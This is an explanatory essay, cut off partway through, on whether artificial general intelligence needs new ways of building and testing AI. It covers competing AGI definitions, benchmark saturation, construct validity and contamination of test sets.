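# Does artificial general intelligence require new ways of designing and testing AI, beyond benchmarks?

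## Two separate claims: that AI must be tested differently and that it must be built differently

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though researchers dispute the exact definition and have no agreed test for it. They compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores have risen very fast, but many researchers hold that this rise is not progress toward AGI. Some mean that the tests are wrong, some mean that the systems are wrong, and many mean both without separating the two claims. The distinction matters because the claims need different evidence.

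### Models, agents and harnesses

Most of the systems in this dispute are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In rough outline, training software feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting network continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, so developers usually train it further, for example on samples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output.

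A reasoning model is an LLM further trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically give the model many problems and reinforce the attempts that end in a correct answer. This is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

An agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It might issue a command to a computer, receive the result, choose the next command, and continue until the task is finished. The model can't do this alone because it only takes in and produces text (or images). The software around it, called the harness, passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

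A model's score depends on both the model and its harness, and the harness can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of puzzle games with two harnesses. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but the mechanism is plausible, because a player that forgets its plans after each move will play badly.

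Scaling means improving a system with more data, computation or parameters while keeping its basic design. It is not always clear what counts as the basic design. Reasoning models came from a new kind of training on the same kind of network, and a better harness, the software around the network, leaves the network unchanged. Two people can disagree about whether "existing designs" will reach AGI because one means the bare network and the other means the network plus everything developers now put around it.

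### How a benchmark is made and scored

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One question asks for the closed syllables (those that end in a consonant) in some Biblical Hebrew, based on the latest scholarship on one pronunciation tradition. The organizers tried every question on the leading AI models and rejected any that an AI could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This guaranteed low scores at the start, which can make the later rise look steeper.

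In the simplest case, the tester scores such a test by giving the system each question, comparing its answer with the key, and reporting the percentage correct. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes how the firm's scoring varies with the task. On a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, a second language model judges whether each answer matches the key. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works at a computer's command line, the system attempts each of 66 tasks three times, and automated checks determine whether each attempt passes. Long pieces of office work have no single right answer, so the firm grades the finished files against a rubric, compares systems in pairs, and converts the wins and losses into a rating like those of chess players.

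### How benchmarks came to stand for progress

In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. If the judge can't reliably tell, the machine passes. For decades this was the best-known standard for machine intelligence, and chess served as a rough stand-in for thinking. Both lost their standing as measures of intelligence around the time machines met them. Chess mattered less after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, the result barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

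The imitation game was never much use for everyday research, because the result depends on the judge and it can't rank two programs that both fail. Shared test sets made such comparisons possible. ImageNet, a large collection of human-labeled photographs, let every team run its system on the same pictures and report one comparable number. By 2015 a vision model had beaten estimated human performance at classifying objects. Language researchers did the same with GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, and then with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei says that basically every language paper used GLUE and SuperGLUE before LLMs, and almost every LLM paper used MMLU after. Wei also calls benchmarks incentives for the research community, and argues that a key part of a team leader's job is to dictate which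 one to optimize. Critics of benchmarks worry about this same influence on research.

MMLU then went the way of ImageNet. Several leading models score above 90, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score at all. (The same paper cautions that a developer may leave out a test for reasons of cost or strategy.)

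A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. A recent case is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People with doctorates score about 65% in their own field, while CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks* lists the five best models of April 2026 at between 90.1% and 91.9%, a range of fewer than four questions. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its main index because models had saturated it.

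Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ on a benchmark, and compare the gap between them with the noise to expect from a test of $n$ questions:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

$S$ lies between 0 and 1, and it approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. The GPQA Diamond scores above give about 0.97, well within the paper's "very high" range (0.9 and up). The square root around $n$ was chosen to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the analysis. With plain $n$, the same scores give about 0.68, just short of the paper's cutoff for high saturation, so I wouldn't rely on any single value.

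By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. But the index only measures how closely the top systems' scores cluster, so a benchmark counts as saturated even if the five best models all score around 30% and are far from solving it. Akhtar and colleagues call such cases stagnation and concede that it is often hard to tell apart from saturation. They add that saturation can be a good sign, because if a benchmark is a valid measure of a task, scores clustered near the ceiling mean that the systems have mastered it.

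Replacement tests don't last long either. Leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and tests that their makers expected to stay hard for years now saturate in months. Evaluators have been moving from exam questions to expert tasks that take hours. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* links this shift to changes in what developers train for.

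### Two claims, four positions

The measurement claim is that existing benchmarks cannot show progress toward AGI, so the field needs new kinds of assessment. The design claim is that existing designs cannot produce AGI, however far developers scale them.

AI might need to be tested differently without needing to be built differently, and vice versa. If the benchmarks are bad, existing systems could be further from AGI than their scores suggest, or closer. If current designs can't lead to AGI, ordinary benchmarks might still be adequate for showing it, for example if scores stayed flat for a long time despite any amount of scaling. People hold most of the possible combinations of views on the two claims, although few people's views match one exactly.

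François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar puzzles, appears to accept both claims. His objection on measurement, according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), is that developers can raise task performance with large amounts of data or narrow optimization. On design, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints an older remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into LLMs. That remark is weaker than the claim that AI must be built differently, since LLMs could delay AGI and still lead to it. It also may not reflect his present view.

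In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, who has worked on LLM agents, accepts a version of the claim about testing but is content with the way AI is already built. He argues that a single recipe, combining language models, reasoning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), works for software engineering, creative writing and olympiad mathematics. In his view, the field still lacks a good account of which problems to set and how to measure real progress on them, so "evaluation becomes more important than training".

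It is harder to find anyone who argues that AI should be built differently but tested as it is now. Case and Danger come close in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their puzzle solver uses no neural network and searches for short programs that explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task, and they offer that score on an existing benchmark as a reason to put more symbolic reasoning into AI. They don't want to abandon neural networks, and they don't argue that LLMs can never reach AGI. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues more firmly for a different design, and his argument doesn't depend on benchmarks being flawed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence and argues for agents that keep learning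 from their own experience.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, comes closest to rejecting both claims. Fletcher and Khan report her speculation that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, which would make the design claim false. Her evidence is that Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. Because this compares Claude with people at work and is not a benchmark score, it is more direct evidence against the design claim than against the measurement claim.

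### The argument that joins the claims

People who accept both claims usually have something like the following argument in mind:

1. AGI is general: it covers tasks of many kinds, including unfamiliar ones.
2. Benchmark scores show skill at known kinds of task.
3. So benchmark scores do not show progress toward AGI.
4. Existing designs gain their scores by means that do not produce generality.
5. So AGI needs new designs.

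Step 3 is the core of the measurement claim, and step 5 amounts to the design claim. Critics have attacked every step of the argument.

Some scientists doubt that the definition in Step 1 describes anything. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* If Gopnik is right, both sides are arguing about how close AI is to something that doesn't exist, and the useful question is which particular abilities a system has.

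*How to test for artificial general intelligence* summarizes the critics' case on step 2, which is that developers know the test set in advance and tune to it at least indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. The essay instead proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs the tasks freely and doesn't reveal them beforehand. One reply is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does, so that a system has to improve on more than one narrow kind of task to score higher. The two sides disagree about whether a combined score on known tasks is good evidence of performance on unknown ones.

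Even if we grant steps 1 and 2, step 3 doesn't strictly follow. Skill at known tasks could be a sign of generality without being the same thing, as a fever is a sign of infection. Fletcher and Khan treat benchmark performance as probably necessary but insufficient evidence for AGI, which is a much weaker claim than that it is no evidence. The strong reading of step 3 needs the further premise that scores could keep rising, across ever more kinds of task, without any increase in generality.

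The argument probably depends most on step 4, but step 3 limits the evidence that can support it. Someone who denies that scores reveal generality can't cite low scores to show that a system lacks it. They need other evidence, such as how the systems learn or how they fail outside tests. Opponents of step 4 cite results on tests of unfamiliar problems, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special test setup, reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

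A developer who accepted everything before step 5 could still keep the network and change the training, or give the agent a better memory through its harness. Some researchers would call the result a new design and others an improved version of the old one, so whether the design claim is true can depend on what counts as a new design.

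## What AGI means and what each definition accepts as evidence

Whether a benchmark can show progress toward AGI depends on how AGI is defined, and quite different evidence counts under each of the main definitions. One is based on how well a system would do across every environment that a computer could simulate. Another is based on whether a system outperforms people at most paid work, regardless of its mental abilities.

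Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper for machines that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence wherever an operation needs it. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The book's definition also required the system to learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created.

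### Universal intelligence

Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most mathematical definition of machine intelligence in a 2007 paper. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything the agent can interact with in steps: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Chess is one example, with a reward for winning, and a maze is another. The formula is

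$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 128 times as much as one with a 17-bit program. The weighted sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

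No one can compute this number. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will run forever. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists an approximation by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, who test agents in automatically generated interactive environments.

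The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Any universal computer can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so complexities on two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference is often harmless, but here 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that changing the machine can move the same agent from near the top of the scale to near the bottom. Suppose an agent always presses the same button, and an environment rewards it for doing so but never gives a reward again after the first deviation. On a reference machine that gives this environment a very short program, the environment has nearly all the weight, and the agent scores about as high as any agent can. On another machine, the same agent scores near the bottom. Nobody would choose either machine in practice, but the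 definition has no rule for choosing a sensible one.

The formula also has no threshold at which a system becomes an AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Legg and Hutter preferred the term "universal intelligence" because they found human intelligence "far too limited" as a standard. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible, partly because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. I don't think the theorem settles this, because it counts all problems equally, while Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues' other argument, that no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments, is harder to answer.

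### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed something similar in 2005, arguing that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people get paid for. Evidence for this kind of AGI would come from comparing AI with human workers. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* takes the definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and says this is clearly not yet the case.

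The definition has the advantage of not requiring a theory of intelligence. But "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and whether a system qualifies depends on which is meant and on whether physical work counts. Goldfeder and colleagues add that testers would have to check performance on an ever-growing set of tasks.

Profit alone is a poor measure of AGI. According to *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper objects that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also generate billions. A system could also have the required ability for years before companies reorganize their work around it, so low sales wouldn't show that AGI is absent.

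### Comparing systems with people

Most other definitions compare AI with humans, but they differ on which humans. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, from 2023, separates how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. In Todd's summary of its thresholds, a "competent AGI" matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert AGI" matches the 90th, and a superintelligence beats everyone. Comparing systems with skilled adults makes the standard much harder to meet. Most adults can't translate Hungarian, so a bad translation program beats most of them, but it doesn't beat most translators.

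Legg has also described a lower bar, "minimal AGI", for an agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He suggests testing a system on a broad set of tasks with known human performance, then having a team search for any ordinary cognitive task on which it still fails. The search can find failures that a fixed benchmark would miss, but it can't prove that no such task exists.

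DeepMind's more recent framework, by Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (of text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

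Under their proposal, testers would give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private test items that independent auditors have checked. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, testers would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms, which gives a profile of ten results rather than one score.

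By this standard, a system that falls below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. That profile is more demanding than it sounds. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would have it. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5 (and scores were normally distributed), the figure would be about one in eleven. Because the sample isn't restricted to specialists, a system could beat the median adult at legal reasoning and still be a bad lawyer.

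Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore how a system gets its results. A neural network, a symbolic program and a mixture of the two would all take the same tests, so nothing in the framework supports the claim that AGI needs a new design. They do support a version of the claim about testing. They judge existing benchmarks insufficient because many good ones are public and coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition has large gaps. But so far the framework is a plan for better tests, and the paper's only profiles are of hypothetical systems.

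Testing whole systems also creates a practical problem, because a history quiz no longer tests a model's memory if the model can search the web. Burnell and colleagues would include a system's built-in tools and give human participants the same ones, but decide case by case which tools would spoil a test.

### The ten-domain score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult," and they have scored real models against this definition. They divide ability into ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

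| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This is a jagged profile, with some abilities at or above the human level and others far below it. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. A typical memory task is to summarize the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall but did not improve on it in long-term memory storage. The total score can therefore rise without any progress on the ability that keeps a system from qualifying as AGI.

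The assessment specifies tasks and gives examples rather than using a fixed dataset, and anyone can test a system by hand using the best available materials. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this makes their definition more robust than an automatic benchmark, since solving the examples doesn't count as solving the task. But two graders can reach different totals. The examples are also specific to English, and other weightings would be reasonable.

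Unlike Burnell and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues care to some extent how a system succeeds. They describe "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, developers can feed a model a huge amount of text at once because it can't store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an inefficient workaround that breaks down on tasks needing weeks of context, whereas a tester who looks only at results would give full credit for as long as it worked. So a better harness could move a system closer to AGI when judged only by results, but merely hide a defect by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard.

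The 57% figure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a good harness to score higher, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

### Two systems that both average 60

Suppose one system scores 60% in all ten domains, and another scores 100% in six and 0% in four. Both have a total score of 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a tie can be misleading. In their example, a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits it. They recommend reporting all ten domain scores.

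Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes the way of averaging, using the generalized mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $s_i$ are the scores in the $n$ domains, and $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At $p=1$, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. At $p=0$, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the scores). Below zero, weak domains lower $M_p$ still more. Fourati replaces any score of zero with a tiny positive number. The final measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

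The even system scores 60 at every value of $p$. The uneven one scores 60 at $p=1$, 36 at $p=0.5$ and less than 1 at $p=0$, and its final score is about 16. When Fourati applied the measure to the real models, GPT-5's score fell from 58% (one percentage point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's fell from 27% to 7%.

The exact scores don't mean much. Replacing each zero with 1 point out of 100, instead of Fourati's tiny number, raises the uneven system's score from about 16 to about 23, and few tests can distinguish an ability of zero from one of 1%. Fourati notes that GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 puzzle scores, roughly 10% to 18% depending on the version, are closer to 24% than to 58%, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

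The principle also produces a ranking of general intelligence that almost nobody would accept. A deaf adult who scores zero for auditory processing and full marks in the other nine domains has an ordinary average of 90, but Fourati's measure gives less than 40, well below the system that is mediocre at everything. The severe penalty is more plausible for memory or reasoning, which most other abilities depend on. So the disagreement is about which abilities are essential, and no choice of $p$ can settle that.

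The other definitions rank the two systems differently, often depending on what a score of 60 means. If it means outperforming 60% of people, the even system is above the human median in all ten faculties and ranks well ahead in DeepMind's framework. If 100 is the human level, as in the ten-domain score, the even system falls short of people in all ten faculties, the uneven one matches them in six, and neither is a minimal AGI.

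Under OpenAI's definition, the uneven system could be closer to AGI if many jobs need only its six strong abilities and it outperforms people in those jobs. If nearly every job needs one of the four missing abilities, it may be unable to do any of those jobs well. Universal intelligence is a weighted sum, so success in some environments can make up for failure in others. Ten domain scores aren't enough to tell which system would score higher on it.

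### Claims that AGI is already here

In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* comment that current LLMs already have general intelligence. Their university's account, by Erika Johnson, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They say leading models meet the first two tiers. They consider it unfair to demand the third, perfection or a humanlike mind from a machine, because nobody demands these from a person.

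Much of their case rests on a comparison with how we judge each other. They argue that we infer people's intelligence from behavior, without looking inside their heads, and that we credit individuals with it "on the basis of much weaker evidence" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

That comparison is weaker than it looks because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, so we can infer a lot about a person from a little evidence. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but couldn't store a memory. When a system's abilities are this uneven, success on one kind of task is weaker evidence of success on another, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before calling the system general.

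The comment's definition also seems to shift. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and co-authors slip from general intelligence to AGI. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story argues that Chen and co-authors dismiss the demand for a body as biased toward humans, even though they started with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, which already uses humans as the standard. An alien mind that communicates only by radio might well be intelligent and still not fit that definition. Chen and co-authors, who cite Stephen Hawking, can answer that physical skill isn't cognitive, but then they need to say which tasks count as cognitive.

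The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, in the same discussion, to inferring intelligence from behavior alone. A large enough look-up table could in principle give a suitable reply to every possible typed message, and no one would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts the inference for people because we already know that a human brain produced the behavior. The origin of LLMs is just as relevant, since engineers built them in a way quite unlike how people grow up and learn. This is a good argument against defining intelligence as behavior. It matters less for definitions of AGI based only on what a system can do, because a machine that really could do all human cognitive work would meet them however it worked inside.

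The claims from industry are less precise. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026) notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was a claim about a period in history, and that OpenAI didn't officially declare it had built AGI. Brockman also acknowledged that the AGI trigger in OpenAI's old contract no longer exists, and described AGI as more of a mission or spiritual concept. Elsewhere he went further, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society, neither man specified a definition or a test.

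Astra's results are impressive but mixed. AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. AGI Society points out that adding up what several systems can do doesn't show that any one of them is general.

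Some researchers think AGI arrived long before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says it came with the first LLMs, because generality is separate from skill. Those models were clumsy but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, unlike a calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts this with the views of two AGI pioneers. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should need far less data and computing power. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

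Agüera y Arcas has a point about generality, since AGI has been here for years if it only means a system that can attempt many kinds of task. But most of the definitions above also require human-level performance across those tasks, and none of these claims comes with evidence of that. Todd also objects that people who hear that AGI is already here, and see little change, may conclude it was never a big deal. Some of the weaknesses Todd lists, such as trouble with simple web navigation, were those of models from before Astra and may no longer apply.

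Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, answered Huang by pointing to ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. That threshold is arbitrary, but it was set in advance and is much easier to check than a claim that an era has begun.

### Replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

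Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would rather drop the term AGI. They argue that people only seem general because we can't see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but is hopeless against a modern chess program. Evolution made us good at learning what mattered for survival, and we mistook that range for the full range of possible tasks.

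Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. The main measure would be how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, although Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" in it. They also draw conclusions about how to build such systems, but someone could accept the definition without those conclusions.

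Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about the limits, but it isn't clear that this makes AGI an incoherent idea. Most of the definitions above use "general" loosely, without requiring a system to do everything. They fault OpenAI's definition because no one can list all the economically valuable tasks, but their own proposal relies on "anything important", which is at least as hard to list. Speed of learning is easier to measure, though testers would still have to choose which new tasks to set and decide how much the system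 already knew.

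## What a benchmark score shows about ability

Most of these definitions require measuring abilities such as reasoning or memory, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits like personality. It also matters for AI because a tester can see a system's answers but has no separate measure of its reasoning ability to compare them with.

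Consider the step from "the system scored 90% on a reasoning test" to "the system can reason". The score only tells us that 90% of the answers matched the key, while the conclusion also covers problems the system has never tried. To get there, we have to assume that:

- the questions are a fair sample of the problems that call for reasoning
- no shortcut gives the right answer without reasoning
- the questions are new to the system
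- the system would do about as well under other conditions, such as with different wording

The margin of error on a benchmark score only accounts for chance in which questions were chosen. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. That margin would be the same if the system had memorized half the answers from the web.

When an assumption fails, the system can also look worse than it is. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required a specific output format. Producing that format can itself be hard for a model, so a system can reason correctly and still lose marks.

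### Whether any finite test can stand for general ability

The best-known criticism of the idea of a fair sample is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The rooms are organized haphazardly, with one for carrots and another for things that can tickle you. When Grover thinks he has seen everything, he opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

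Raji and colleagues think that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks, mainly ImageNet and GLUE, as stand-ins for general ability. More than a tenth of the 1,000 categories in the standard ImageNet contest are dog breeds, which is far too many for a summary of human vision. GLUE's makers likewise chose its language tasks, and no theory establishes that those tasks add up to understanding language. A bigger or more diverse dataset wouldn't help, in their view, because any finite collection still reflects somebody's choices. They would rather researchers made narrower claims about what each test measures and also used other methods, such as audits and close study of a system's errors.

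An obvious objection is that finite samples stand for much larger populations all the time. A poll of 1,000 voters can say a lot about millions. But a pollster knows roughly who the voters are and can draw from them at random, whereas nobody has a list of all the tasks that need intelligence, or agreed weights for them. (Legg and Hutter's formula supplies both, but nobody can compute it.)

The argument is strong against the claim that any one benchmark measures general ability, but much weaker against the claim that benchmarks provide some evidence of it. If a system does well on many tests that different people built for different reasons, it is less likely that they all favor the same narrow skill. This evidence is weaker the more alike the tests are, and test makers do share habits, such as preferring questions that are easy to score.

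### What 445 benchmark papers did

Bean and colleagues looked at how often benchmark makers back up their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences (2018 to 2024 for machine learning, 2020 to 2024 for language research) and used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189. An LLM then screened out papers that didn't fit, such as those that introduced no benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445.

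For each paper, one expert answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it was scored and what the authors concluded. Two people each answered the questions for the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so differences of a few percentage points in the results don't mean much.

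| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---:|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared scores with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

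Even the top row flatters the field, since 47.8% of the definitions were of things whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness".

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to test, measure only that ability, choose items that represent it, and disclose the limits of any data reused from older tests. Benchmark makers should also prepare for contamination, use proper statistics, study the errors that systems make, and explain why the test is valid. Bean and colleagues give AIME, a mathematics contest, as an example of an unrepresentative test. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score is weak evidence of how well it solves problems with large numbers.

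The review shows that makers often don't justify their tests, but it doesn't show that the tests are invalid. It also leaves out many benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school math. They are more doubtful about using it to test logical reasoning in general. How well a score supports a claim about ability therefore depends on how broad the claim is.

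### Questions the system has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Text from the web often includes benchmark questions and their answers. Suppose a system has memorized a fraction $c$ of a test and can solve a fraction $a$ of the rest. Its score is

$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

A system that scores 90% after memorizing half the test can solve 80% of new questions. If it has memorized three quarters, it can solve 60%. Contamination has to be extensive to make a high score worthless, but a little is enough to reverse the ranking of two systems whose scores are a point apart.

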